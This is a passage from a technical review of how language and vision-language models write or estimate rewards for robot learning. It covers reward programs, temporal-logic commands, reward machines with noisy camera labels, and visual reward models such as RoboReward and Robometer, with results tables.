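A Eureka-style search did at least as well as repair with warnings. With the same number of Haiku calls and the same amount of training, choosing the better of two programs and revising it twice gave 98.4% and 61.7%, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for repair, though these differences were not significant either. On the key-and-door task, the choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in results, so writing several programs and testing them all is a sensible precaution.

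The warnings can also make the reward worse, since they need a correct measure of success as much as the search does. Simulated running tasks have no test of success, so the software recorded a success rate of 0 alongside an average reward of about 2,000. This triggered the reward-hacking warning in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

### What reading the code can catch

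A reward program is much easier to inspect than a neural network. Someone reading the draft for the middle drawer can see that it gives reward for every step near the handle, and can compare the total reward for waiting with the total for finishing. They can also notice a missing term, as in Yu and colleagues' drawer task, or a wrong sign.

The code does not show what its variables refer to. `joint_pos[1]` is the second entry in the simulator's list of joint positions. That entry is the middle drawer if the list contains only three drawers, but a door if two cupboard doors come first. To find out which, the developer has to move each part in the simulator and watch which number changes.

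Reading the reward code also doesn't show what the search will find. Yu and colleagues used four spoken-style instructions to teach their simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk. According to the documentation for the published code, Google DeepMind's *language to reward 2023*, the simulated motors in that demonstration were unrealistically strong, and moonwalking is impossible in the version provided. The fault was in the simulated robot, so reading the reward would not have revealed it.

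Long reward programs are harder to judge because their terms interact. Ma and colleagues report that most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and that a few correlated negatively but still produced much better results. A reader who rejected every unfamiliar program would discard some of the best ones, so readers have to judge the code together with the behaviour it produces.

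### Feedback from people

People can also comment on the robot's behaviour and let the language model revise the code. In Yu and colleagues' system, a user who has told the robot to lift its paw can say "Lift it even higher", and GPT-4 raises the target height. FLEX responds similarly to remarks about coffee and laptops.

Ma and colleagues used written comments in place of the fitness function to teach a simulated humanoid to run. They showed 20 people two videos in random order, one of this runner and one of the runner from Eureka's usual automatic search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, which was a little slower but had a safer, more stable gait. The fitness function for this task measured only forward progress, so the automatic search did not select for stability.

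In another experiment, the researchers gave Eureka a human-written reward as its first program. On every task they tried, the resulting reward worked better than both the human one and the one Eureka wrote from scratch. They suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. If so, a robot's owner can usefully say "keep the drawer on its rails" and let the model work out the formula.

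A more detailed command can make some corrections unnecessary. *RoboInspector* (Ying, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied generated code that controls a robot directly. Adding the destination and the limits of the workspace to the command "throw the rubbish" raised average success from 50% to 69%.

Comments cover only what the person sees. Someone who watches the robot open a drawer in a simulator with no vase won't mention the vase. A model that comments on the video in the person's place has the same limit. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* describes a system in which one model comments on a video of simulated muscle-driven movement and another revises the reward code.

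### From the simulator to the kitchen

A simulator gives the drawer's exact position at every step as `joint_pos[1]`, but a real kitchen has no such variable unless someone fits a sensor to the drawer. Wang and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with reliable, structured information about the state, and say they haven't shown that the method works from raw images.

One way to avoid this problem is to estimate the variables from camera images. For a real arm, Yu and colleagues used an object detector and depth readings to fit a box around each object, and a printed marker to locate the table. They also added a term that discourages fast movements, because the controller kept producing movements that real hardware couldn't perform. They demonstrated pushing and grasping, but reported example runs instead of success rates. A box around a cabinet wouldn't be enough for "open the middle drawer",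 since the reward also depends on how far the drawer has moved relative to the rest of the cabinet.

The alternative is to use the reward only in simulation and transfer the trained policy, as DrEureka (2024), a successor to Eureka, does. Its language model writes the reward and chooses how widely the simulator should vary properties such as friction, so that the policy can cope with a real robot that differs from the simulated one. The researchers also had to add to the prompt a safety instruction that asks for stable, smooth movement, a condition that the command left out and that matters only on real hardware. Without this instruction, the search favoured speed in simulation and produced movements that transferred poorly to the real robot.

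A policy trained this way can open a drawer using only the robot's cameras and joint sensors. But the robot can't compute the reward in the kitchen, so it can't use the reward to practise there or to check whether it has succeeded. If the policy fails on a new cabinet, someone has to model that cabinet in the simulator or give the robot a reward it can compute from what it sees.

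## Commands about order, repetition and what to avoid

A reward program that reads only the current state can score "open the middle drawer", but not "close the drawer, then lock it, and never touch the window". Suppose two attempts end in the same state, with the drawer closed and locked and the gripper far from the window, but in one the robot leaned on the window halfway through. A rule that uses only the final state gives both attempts the same reward.

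Subtracting points when the gripper touches the window may not enforce the owner's "never". If a touch loses 10 points and finishing the task earns 50, a robot that touches the window once while reaching for the drawer still gains 40. The software can subtract the 10 as soon as it detects the touch, but to withhold the 50 at the end, it has to keep a record of the touch.

The policy also has to take into account what the robot has already done. The task "Open the middle drawer, then close it" starts and ends with the drawer closed. When the drawer is 10 cm out, the robot should pull if it hasn't yet opened the drawer fully and push if it has. Researchers call a reward that depends on the past non-Markovian. The usual fix is to add the task's current stage to the state.

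### Writing the command in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It combines propositions with the usual signs for "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time:

- $\mathbf{X}\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at the next step.
- $\mathbf{F}\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\mathbf{G}\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.
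- $\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi_2$: $\varphi_2$ holds now or later, and $\varphi_1$ holds at every step before that.

| Command | Formula |
|---|---|
| Open the drawer, then close it | $\mathbf{F}(\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{closed})$ |
| Open the drawer twice | $\mathbf{F}(\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{F}(\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{open}))$ |
| Keep the drawer closed until the cat has left the room | $\text{closed}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{catGone}$ |
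| Close the drawer, then lock it, and never touch the window | $\mathbf{G}(\text{locked} \rightarrow \text{closed}) \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{locked} \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{touchWindow}$ |

The last formula requires that the drawer is never locked while open, that it is locked at some point, and that the robot never touches the window.

Small differences between formulas change which behaviors satisfy them. Without "closed" in the middle, the second formula would be true of a drawer that opens once and stays open. The third is false if the cat never leaves, even if the robot keeps the drawer closed all day, because **U** requires its second condition to come true eventually. The owner probably meant the weaker version of **U**, which also allows the drawer to stay closed forever.

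### From goals to formulas

Karamcheti and colleagues built a network called DRAGGN that determines whether a command names a goal or prescribes movements. One part of the network predicts the type of task, such as "go up", and another predicts its argument, such as "4 steps". When the two parts were fully separate, the network correctly interpreted 97.0% of the movement commands whose combination of type and argument did not appear in the training data. An earlier network that chose from a list of complete combinations got none of them right.

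Neither network could handle "Go up three steps, then down two steps, then left five steps" unless someone first split it into three commands. Karamcheti and colleagues point out that "go to the blue room, but avoid going through the red hallway" can't be expressed as a sequence of actions or an ordinary reward function.

A year later, Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications*, trained a network on commands from Cleanup World, the floor plan of coloured rooms, paired with LTL formulas. The network outputs formulas, so it can express both order and avoidance. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, report its accuracy as 95.51%, but note that the commands cover only six formula structures and that such systems need retraining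 for every new environment.

Lang2LTL, the system that Liu and colleagues built, avoids this retraining by separating the names of places from the structure of the sentence. Given "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank", GPT-4 picks out the two phrases that refer to places. The system matches each phrase to an entry in a map database and replaces it with a letter, which leaves "Go to A, but only after visiting B". A smaller language model, trained on such sentences, translates this into

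$$\mathbf{F}A \wedge (\neg A\ \mathbf{U}\ B)$$

and the system puts the places back. Only the map has to change for a new city.

Lang2LTL translated 81.83% of commands correctly in 21 cities that were not in its training data. The researchers made these commands by inserting GPT-4's descriptions of landmarks into sentences they had already collected. On map commands that another team had gathered from Mechanical Turk workers, accuracy was only 49.40%. Accuracy also fell on formula structures absent from the training data. If the map contains two branches of the same café, the system picks one at random. To choose the right one, it would need to ask the speaker which they meant.

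The researchers also ran Lang2LTL on a four-legged robot, where it correctly interpreted 52 commands. Twelve of these were impossible to carry out, and the planner detected this and stopped. Code as Policies, which writes a program instead of a formula, behaved acceptably on 23 of the 52 and did not detect the impossible ones. The comparison probably favours Lang2LTL, because the 52 appear to include only commands that it had translated correctly. But a formula still has an advantage over ordinary code, because a planner can use it to detect an impossible command before the robot moves.

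### Reward machines

An LTL formula is true or false of a whole attempt, so a reward based on it alone may come only at the end. A reward machine can also reward the steps along the way. It is a finite automaton, which means that it has a fixed set of stages and rules for moving between them. This one represents the command about the drawer, the lock and the window:

| Current stage | What happens | Next stage | Reward |
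|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The drawer is closed | Drawer closed | 0.2 |
| Start | The drawer is locked while open | Failed | 0 |
| Drawer closed | The drawer opens again | Start | −0.2 |
| Drawer closed | The drawer is locked | Finished | 1 |
| Start or drawer closed | The robot touches the window | Failed | 0 |

If several conditions hold at once, touching the window takes priority. If none holds, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. The attempt ends when the machine reaches "finished" or "failed". A robot that closes the drawer and locks it earns 1.2 in total. One that closes the drawer but touches the window before locking the drawer gets 0.2, because touching the window ends the attempt.

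At each step, a labelling function reports the set $L_t$ of propositions that are true. The machine then moves from stage $u_t$ to stage $u_{t+1}$ and gives a reward:

$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, L_t), \qquad r_t = \delta_r(u_t, u_{t+1})$$

The policy receives the stage along with its usual observations, so it can tell whether a half-open drawer needs a pull or a push.

### Machines written by a language model

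A person can write a small machine by hand, but long tasks need more stages and more rules for setbacks. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write the machines from a task description. A second model or a person criticises each draft. GPT-4o also writes a Python function to test each proposition and a short instruction for each stage, such as "pick up a blue key". The policy receives a numerical encoding of this instruction, which helps it reuse what it learned about blue keys when fetching a red one.

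In one grid-world puzzle, the machine gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up a key, 0.3 for opening a door and 1 for reaching the goal, and subtracts 0.2 if the agent drops the key. On three harder puzzles, agents trained with such machines earned almost the maximum reward, while the same learning algorithm without a machine made no progress.

People still had to correct some of the reward machines. In one puzzle, GPT-4o left out the possibility that the agent might drop the key. In another, it included too few intermediate rewards. On the robot-arm tasks, its rewards led the arm to grasp an object but not move it, so a person changed the size of the rewards.

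The paper sets out conditions under which a machine doesn't change which policy is best. One is that no loop through the stages may earn a positive total, because the robot could otherwise keep collecting reward by repeating the loop. The paper claims that all its machines meet this condition, but the printed machine for the robot arm doesn't. It gives 0.2 when the gripper comes near the object and 0.4 for a grasp, then subtracts 0.4 when the gripper lets go. Letting go also returns the machine to the first stage, where the robot can earn the 0.2 again, so each round of grasping and releasing earns a net 0.2.

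The arm still did better on most tasks with the machine than with a reward only for success, so this loop evidently didn't ruin training. A short program could have found it beforehand by adding up the rewards around every loop. This check is much harder to run on an ordinary reward program, which has no fixed list of stages.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues' labelling functions read the simulator's internal state, and they can be wrong too. One is meant to test whether the agent has entered the goal room, but it only checks whether the agent is in the five leftmost columns of the grid. If the goal room were on the right, the machine would reward the agent for entering the wrong part of the map.

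### Labels from camera images

A real kitchen has no internal state to read, so *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model (VLM) as the labelling function. A language model first writes the propositions and the machine. The VLM then answers a separate question about each proposition, such as "Is the drawer open?", using one example image where the answer is yes and one where it is no. The machine keeps track of the order of events, so the VLM never has to judge from a single image whether the robot opened the drawer before closing it.

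Gemma-4-31B produced both the propositions and the machines. Across 12 tasks with 10 runs each, its machines matched expert-written reference machines in 114 of 120 runs. The other six were malformed, for example because two rules applied at once. When the researchers supplied the propositions, all 120 machines matched.

These results depended on asking for a separate small machine for each independent goal. "Open both the drawer and the window" allows either order, so a single machine has to cover both orders. When asked for a single machine, Gemma failed in all 10 runs on this task and on two others with several valid orders. The prompts also contained a good deal of help, such as the fact that the drawer must be unlocked before it can open and advice on when to add a "failed" stage.

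However, Parac and colleagues trained the policies with propositions and machines written by experts, not the ones Gemma had generated. The experiments therefore show separately that a language model can write the machines and that a robot can learn from such machines with VLM labels, but they don't test the full process from English command to trained robot. The 114 matches suggest that training with Gemma's versions would give similar results on these 12 tasks, but they are weak evidence about commands from real owners, who don't supply a list of physical constraints.

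### Tracking the stage when labels are wrong

If the machine accepts every label, a single mistake can move it to the wrong stage, just as one noisy distance reading can trigger a false reward. If a detector reports a closed drawer as open in 5% of images and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 images is about 92%.

Parac and colleagues instead keep a belief, which is a probability for each stage. If $b_t(u)$ is the probability of stage $u$ and $\tilde{L}_t$ is the label from the VLM, the update is

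$$b_{t+1}(u') \propto \sum_u b_t(u) \sum_{L:\ \delta_u(u,L)=u'} P(L \mid u)\, P(\tilde{L}_t \mid L)$$

Here $L$ is the true situation, $P(L \mid u)$ is its probability in stage $u$, and $P(\tilde{L}_t \mid L)$ comes from the detector's error rates. The sum covers every $L$ that would move the machine from $u$ to $u'$.

Take a machine with two stages, "not yet opened" and "opened", which starts in the first with certainty. The detector reports "open" for 90% of open drawers (its true-positive rate) and for 5% of closed ones (its false-positive rate). In the first stage, the prior probability that the drawer is open at any given step is 0.1. If the first label is "open", the probability that the machine should advance is

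$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.09}{0.135} \approx 0.67$$

Naive tracking, which trusts every label, would jump to 1 at once.

In the later stage, an open drawer usually stays open, so suppose the prior there is 0.95. The probability of an "open" label in that stage is then $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.8575$. If the second label is also "open", the new belief is

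$$\frac{0.67 \times 0.8575 + 0.33 \times 0.09}{0.67 \times 0.8575 + 0.33 \times 0.09 + 0.33 \times 0.045} \approx 0.98$$

If the second label is "closed", the belief falls to about 0.26.

The robot's total reward rises and falls with the belief. If opening the drawer is worth 1, the robot receives 0.67 after the first label and another 0.31 if the second confirms it. If the second label is "closed", the robot loses 0.41 instead. So if the first label was mistaken, the robot loses most of the reward it received for it. Naive tracking would let the robot keep all of that reward unless the reward machine had a rule for moving back.

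The priors can also include facts about the scene. In a grid world where every object has a colour and a shape, a label of "red" without a shape is probably a mistake. In Parac and colleagues' example, the belief that the agent has reached a red object rises to only 0.06 after "red" alone, but to 0.84 after "red" and "circle" together.

The update treats each label as independent evidence, which it often isn't. A VLM that mistakes a shadow for a gap above the drawer in one image will probably make the same mistake in the next, and each repeated error will push the belief closer to 1.

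### How well the robots learned

Parac and colleagues tested the method in a grid world, a simulated robot-arm scene and a 3D room seen through the agent's own camera. The policies learned only from recorded data. The table gives success rates, except for the repeated sequence, where it gives the number of completed rounds relative to a perfect-label reference. "Best without a machine" is the best of three methods: imitating the recorded behaviour, asking a VLM when the whole task was finished, and Generative Value Learning, which asks a VLM to estimate progress.

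| Task | Best without a machine | Naive tracking | Belief | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid world** | | | | |
| Three triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, repeatedly | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six objects, ordered by colour | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Three colours in order, no triangles | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Robot arm** | | | | |
| Open: drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
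| Close+Lock: close both, then lock both | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| The same, and open the window | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| **3D room** | | | | |
| Three boxes in order | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Six objects, ordered by colour | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Three balls in order, never a box | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Ball, box, ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

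Using a machine made by far the biggest difference in the grid world and the 3D room, where the labels were accurate enough for naive tracking to work. The belief mattered in the robot-arm scene, where it raised success on "Open" from 0.59 to 0.98. Naive tracking did worse on this task than using a VLM to detect when the job was done.

Some of the belief method's gain in the robot-arm scene may come from its machines, which had extra stages for unlocking the drawer and the window, while naive tracking used simpler ones. A simpler belief method, without those stages or the priors about the scene, reached only 0.49 on "Open". Keeping a probability for each stage evidently isn't enough without good information about what to expect in each one.

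The labels in this scene were much worse than in the worked example. The VLM recognised 90.1% of open drawers, but only 56.3% of its "open" labels were right. The drawer was open in 31.9% of images, so the VLM mislabelled about a third of closed drawers as open. Its window labels were right 59.0% of the time, which is worse than the 63.9% it would have scored by always answering "not fully open". The robot probably succeeded at "Open" partly because the VLM recognised locks with 97 to 98% accuracy, which made the rewards for unlocking reliable.

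"Close+Lock" requires the VLM to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window. The success rate was 0.53 with the VLM's labels and 0.97 with perfect labels. A different learning algorithm reached 0.92 with the same VLM-based reward, so label errors don't limit success to 0.53. That algorithm did worse on the two cube tasks, so switching to it would not be a general solution.

In another grid-world experiment, the researchers flipped 2% of correct labels at random. Naive tracking then put the machine in the wrong stage in 46% of attempts to collect six objects in order of colour. Its success rate was 0.55, compared with 0.79 for the belief method. The belief method needs an estimate of the error rates, which Parac and colleagues obtained from a small set of correctly labelled recordings. When 5% of labels were wrong, assuming an error rate of 10% reduced the success rate from 0.52 to 0, while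 assuming 2.5% did not reduce it.

### What a finite machine can't express

A reward machine can count only as far as its number of stages allows. The command "Take out as many forks as there are plates" needs a separate stage for every possible difference between the two numbers. That is manageable for up to six plates, but no finite machine can handle an unlimited number. Independent goals also multiply the stages. A machine that tracks which of six objects the robot has collected, in any order, needs $2^6 = 64$ stages.

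The propositions are yes-or-no statements, so words like "gently" or "neatly" need a threshold or a separate reward. The machine also can't correct a label that describes the wrong object. Parac and colleagues' robot scene contains only one drawer, so their results don't show whether a VLM asked about the middle drawer of three would answer about that drawer.

For "open the middle drawer", one test of the final state is enough and a machine adds nothing. Machines are worth using when a command depends on order, repetition or a prohibition and the robot can recognise each condition reliably. The developer can check that reliability before training by comparing the labels for each proposition with a set of images with known answers. If the VLM can't recognise a closed drawer, a magnetic switch on the cabinet may help more than a better machine.

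## Scoring camera images against the command

To get rewards from camera images, Parac and colleagues ask a vision-language model (VLM) a separate yes-or-no question about each proposition. A visual reward model instead scores the images against the whole command. Nobody has to choose a threshold or fit a sensor to the cabinet, but the model has to recognise "open" and "middle" from the images alone.

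### How well a picture fits a sentence

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other does the same for a sentence. Training brings the embedding of each image close to that of its own caption and moves it away from those of other captions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine similarity of the two embeddings as a reward:

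$$R(s) = \frac{x \cdot g}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

$x$ is the embedding of the camera image in state $s$, and $g$ is the embedding of a sentence describing the goal. The reward is 1 when $x$ and $g$ point in the same direction. The researchers trained a simulated humanoid to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, using one sentence for each task.

The similarity also depends on everything else in the picture. Suppose it is 0.24 with the middle drawer shut and 0.27 with it open, but switching on a lamp adds 0.04. The robot would then earn more from the lamp than from the drawer. Rocamonde and colleagues reduce this effect with a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a cabinet with three drawers". If $b$ is the embedding of this baseline sentence and $L$ is the line through $b$ and $g$, the corrected reward is

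$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,x + (1-\alpha)\,x - g \bigr\rVert^2$$

with all embeddings scaled to length 1. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the cosine similarity again. At $\alpha = 1$ only the image's position along the line counts, and the line runs from an ordinary cabinet to an open drawer. The lamp then affects the reward only if it happens to move the image along that line.

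*LIV* (Ma, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) trains the embeddings on captioned videos, so that the similarity tends to rise over the course of a task. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary CLIP and adds a penalty for images that resemble the starting one. It also replaces the command with a description of the end state, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". Scoring an image takes about 5 milliseconds, which is fast enough to reward every step. In a small test on simulated tasks, the method recognised forward progress from one stage to the next with 72% accuracy. That is a weak signal on its own, and Zhang and colleagues added it to a hand-written reward.

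The word "middle" is especially hard for this kind of score. A picture of the cabinet with its top drawer open still shows a cabinet and an open drawer, so it probably matches "the middle drawer is open" almost as well as a picture with the middle drawer open. Rocamonde and colleagues list limited spatial reasoning among the causes of the failures they saw.

### Comparisons and yes-or-no answers

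*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows a VLM two images from the robot's attempts and asks which is closer to the goal. A small neural network $r$ then learns to reproduce the answers, using the formula

$$P(x_1 \text{ preferred to } x_2) = \frac{e^{r(x_1)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + e^{r(x_2)}}$$

If the network scores the two images 2 and 1, the formula predicts that the VLM will choose the first with probability 0.73. The network's score is the reward. The researchers chose comparisons because VLMs give noisy and inconsistent answers when asked directly for a score. But a comparison doesn't show whether either attempt succeeded, and each new command needs new comparisons and a new network.

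*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) trained Flamingo, a VLM, to answer yes or no to a question about a video clip, such as "Did the robot open the middle drawer?" People had labelled the training clips as successes or failures. The answer is easy to use as a reward, but it gives no credit for partial progress, such as reaching the handle.

### Why the frames come in random order

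Generative Value Learning (GVL), from *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), prompts a VLM to estimate how much of the task is complete in each frame of a video. GVL shuffles the frames first, so that the VLM has to score each one by its content. If the frames were in order, the VLM could produce plausible scores such as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% without using the images, even if the video only showed the robot waving its arm beside a closed drawer. Software then puts the scores back in chronological order, and if they rise over time, the video probably shows progress on the task.

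Researchers measure this with value-order correlation, which is 1 when the scores rise steadily through the video and −1 when they fall steadily. This test is useful only for successful videos. If the command names the middle drawer but the robot opens the top one, the frames still have a natural order, and a VLM may score the last one highest. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *D&A* that GVL tends to give failed attempts high scores too.

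*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks for the same shortcut by playing a successful video forwards and then backwards. The score should fall as the drawer closes in the reversed half. In one example it keeps rising, which suggests that the model was tracking elapsed time.

### Making failures out of successes

Training a VLM on robot videos should help, but most large collections consist of successful demonstrations. If every training video ends in success, a model can avoid errors in training by always giving the top score at the end, whatever the command. It then gives failures the top score too.

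*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) turns successful videos into failures in two ways. The first, counterfactual relabelling, keeps the video and changes the command. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did move the pepper, and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans commands that the video would satisfy to different degrees. A smaller language model writes out the commands, and GPT-5 mini rejects any that don't match their intended score. The second method keeps the command and cuts the video short, for example before the robot has pulled a handle.

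The scores follow a five-point rubric for the final state. The examples in the last column apply it to the drawer:

| Score | Rubric | Possible final state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal | The top drawer is open and the middle one is shut |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change | The middle drawer is open by a finger's width |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several others are unmet | The drawer is out, but not far enough to reach inside |
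| 4 | One minor requirement is unmet | The drawer is usable but slightly short of fully open |
| 5 | All requirements are met | The middle drawer is fully open |

Lee and colleagues combined these examples with RoboArena, a collection of real attempts, many of them failures, that people had scored. They used 45,072 examples to train two versions of the VLM Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The test set has 2,831 examples with different task descriptions, and a person checked each one.

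They tested 22 models on it. The measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. These are seven of the results:

| Model | Error on the whole test | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
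| Qwen3-VL 8B without the training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Without the artificial failures, the 4B model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Removing only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075. On RoboArena, though, the error hardly changed in either case. RoboArena's real failures all come from one type of robot, and the model evidently didn't learn from them to recognise failures by other robots.

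Training lowered Qwen3-VL 8B's error by 0.227 on the whole test but by only 0.079 on RoboArena, where the failures were real. Much of the gain may come from recognising failures made the same way as those in the training data. GPT-5 mini's second place may also overstate its ability, because it planned and checked the artificial examples, and the people who verified the test set saw its reasoning. On RoboArena it does slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B.

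Models with the same average error can also make different mistakes. One model could have an average error of about 0.67 because it is off by one point in two thirds of episodes, and another because it gives 5 instead of 1 in one sixth of them. In those episodes, the second model would fully reward a robot for doing nothing useful.

### A closed drawer with full marks

Lee and colleagues then used the models' scores as rewards for a real robot arm, which practised two tasks. In one it had to put a toy monkey on a towel, and in the other it had to pull out a drawer. For comparison, a person watched the attempts and gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts:

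| Source of the reward | Pick and place | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

There were so few attempts that the difference between RoboReward and the person on the drawer task is only two successes. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini is large on both tasks.

Gemini's mistakes help explain its results. It gave 5 out of 5 to a video in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but 2 to one in which the robot opened the drawer. It also gave full marks to an attempt that ended with the monkey still hanging above the towel. When the researchers asked it to describe the video of the closed drawer, it correctly identified the box, the handle and the cans in the background, but then wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and the arm dragged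 the box with it. It seems to have filled in what usually happens after a gripper reaches for a handle.

This scene had only one drawer, so even the 80% doesn't show that RoboReward can tell the middle drawer from the top one.

### Learning from comparisons between attempts

A failed attempt is often hard to score. If a robot pulls a drawer halfway out, lets it slide shut and ends with its gripper on the handle, people could reasonably disagree about how much progress it made, but they would agree that a successful attempt is better. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to train on failures that nobody has scored.

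During training, Robometer receives a command and two videos of eight frames each. It predicts which video carries out the command better. For each frame of the first video, it also predicts the progress so far and whether the robot has finished. Training minimises the sum of the three errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

For an expert demonstration of $T$ frames, the correct progress at frame $t$ is $t/T$. Some pairs of videos contrast a success with a failure at the same command. Others show two different tasks but use the command for only one, so the correct progress for the other video is 0 throughout. In a third kind, one video runs partly backwards, so that a drawer, for example, opens and then closes again. The mismatched commands in these pairs come from real tasks, whereas RoboReward's relabelled commands come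 from a language model, whose wording might itself reveal the low score.

Liang and colleagues trained their model on more than a million videos of people and 21 kinds of robot. They tested it on 976 new videos from three universities, some showing robots absent from the training data. Kendall's tau measures how well the final scores put attempts in the right order. It is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total number of pairs. If a failed attempt scores 0.2, a partial one 0.9 and a successful one 0.8, two pairs are in the right order and one is not, so tau is 1/3.

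| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau | Average score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column barely changes. A reward model can follow successful videos almost perfectly and still give failures nearly the same final score, so a developer who tests it only on successes will learn very little about it.

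On the same videos, RoboReward 4B had a tau of 0.50 and GVL, using GPT-5 mini, had 0.19. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, its tau was 0.55, so Robometer's larger training set accounts for more of its lead over RoboReward than the change of method does.

Robometer also outperformed RoboReward on a real arm. A pretrained policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts improved to 85% after at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, and to 55% with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, it reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object. That score also ended the attempt, because the software used it to decide when the robot had finished.

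Rewarding the wrong object does more damage when the robot chooses it often. Suppose a robot told to open the middle drawer does so in 10% of its attempts and opens another drawer in 60%. If the reward model gives full marks to 95% of the correct attempts and 30% of those on the wrong drawer, it rewards 9.5% of all attempts correctly and 18% wrongly. About two thirds of the rewards then go to opening the wrong drawer.

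Robometer has limitations too. It receives only a sample of the frames, so its scores can fail to account for an event early in a long task. It can't detect force or a loose grip until the result is visible. Its training data doesn't cover every rare kind of failure.

### Treating elapsed time as progress

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, rely only on the order of the frames. They took successful or demonstrative videos from 24 collections, picked 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and labelled them from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. They used these frames to train three separate models. The first compares two frames and returns +1 or −1 depending on whether the later one is closer to the goal. The second estimates progress, and the third decides whether the task is complete.

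The progress model's average error was 0.302, compared with 0.378 for the same VLM before training. If the test frames are spread evenly over the 11 labels, both errors are worse than the 0.273 that a model would get by outputting 0.5 every time. Such a model would still be useless as a reward, because it would give every frame the same score.

Even so, all three models raised average success in simulation above that of a policy trained only by imitation, and the progress model helped most. On four real tasks, Wu and colleagues used its scores to weight the recorded examples that the policy imitated, which also improved results. A rough signal can apparently be enough if the policy is already competent. However, these labels contain no failures, so the model can't learn from them to recognize a wrong drawer.

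### Newer general models

The general models in Lee and colleagues' comparison date from 2025. Liu and colleagues tested later ones on 35 tasks for two-armed robots, with videos that include uncorrected errors and both successful and failed attempts to recover. The overall score combines four areas, and some scores can be negative. These models had no examples of the tasks:

| Model | Following progress | Failure and recovery | Overall |
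|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 81.44 | 15.60 | 52.95 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.97 | 12.77 | 48.33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.15 | 4.75 | 41.94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.86 | −2.17 | 37.95 |
| Robometer 4B | 52.90 | 5.27 | 32.83 |
| RoboReward 8B | 42.83 | −13.20 | 1.77 |

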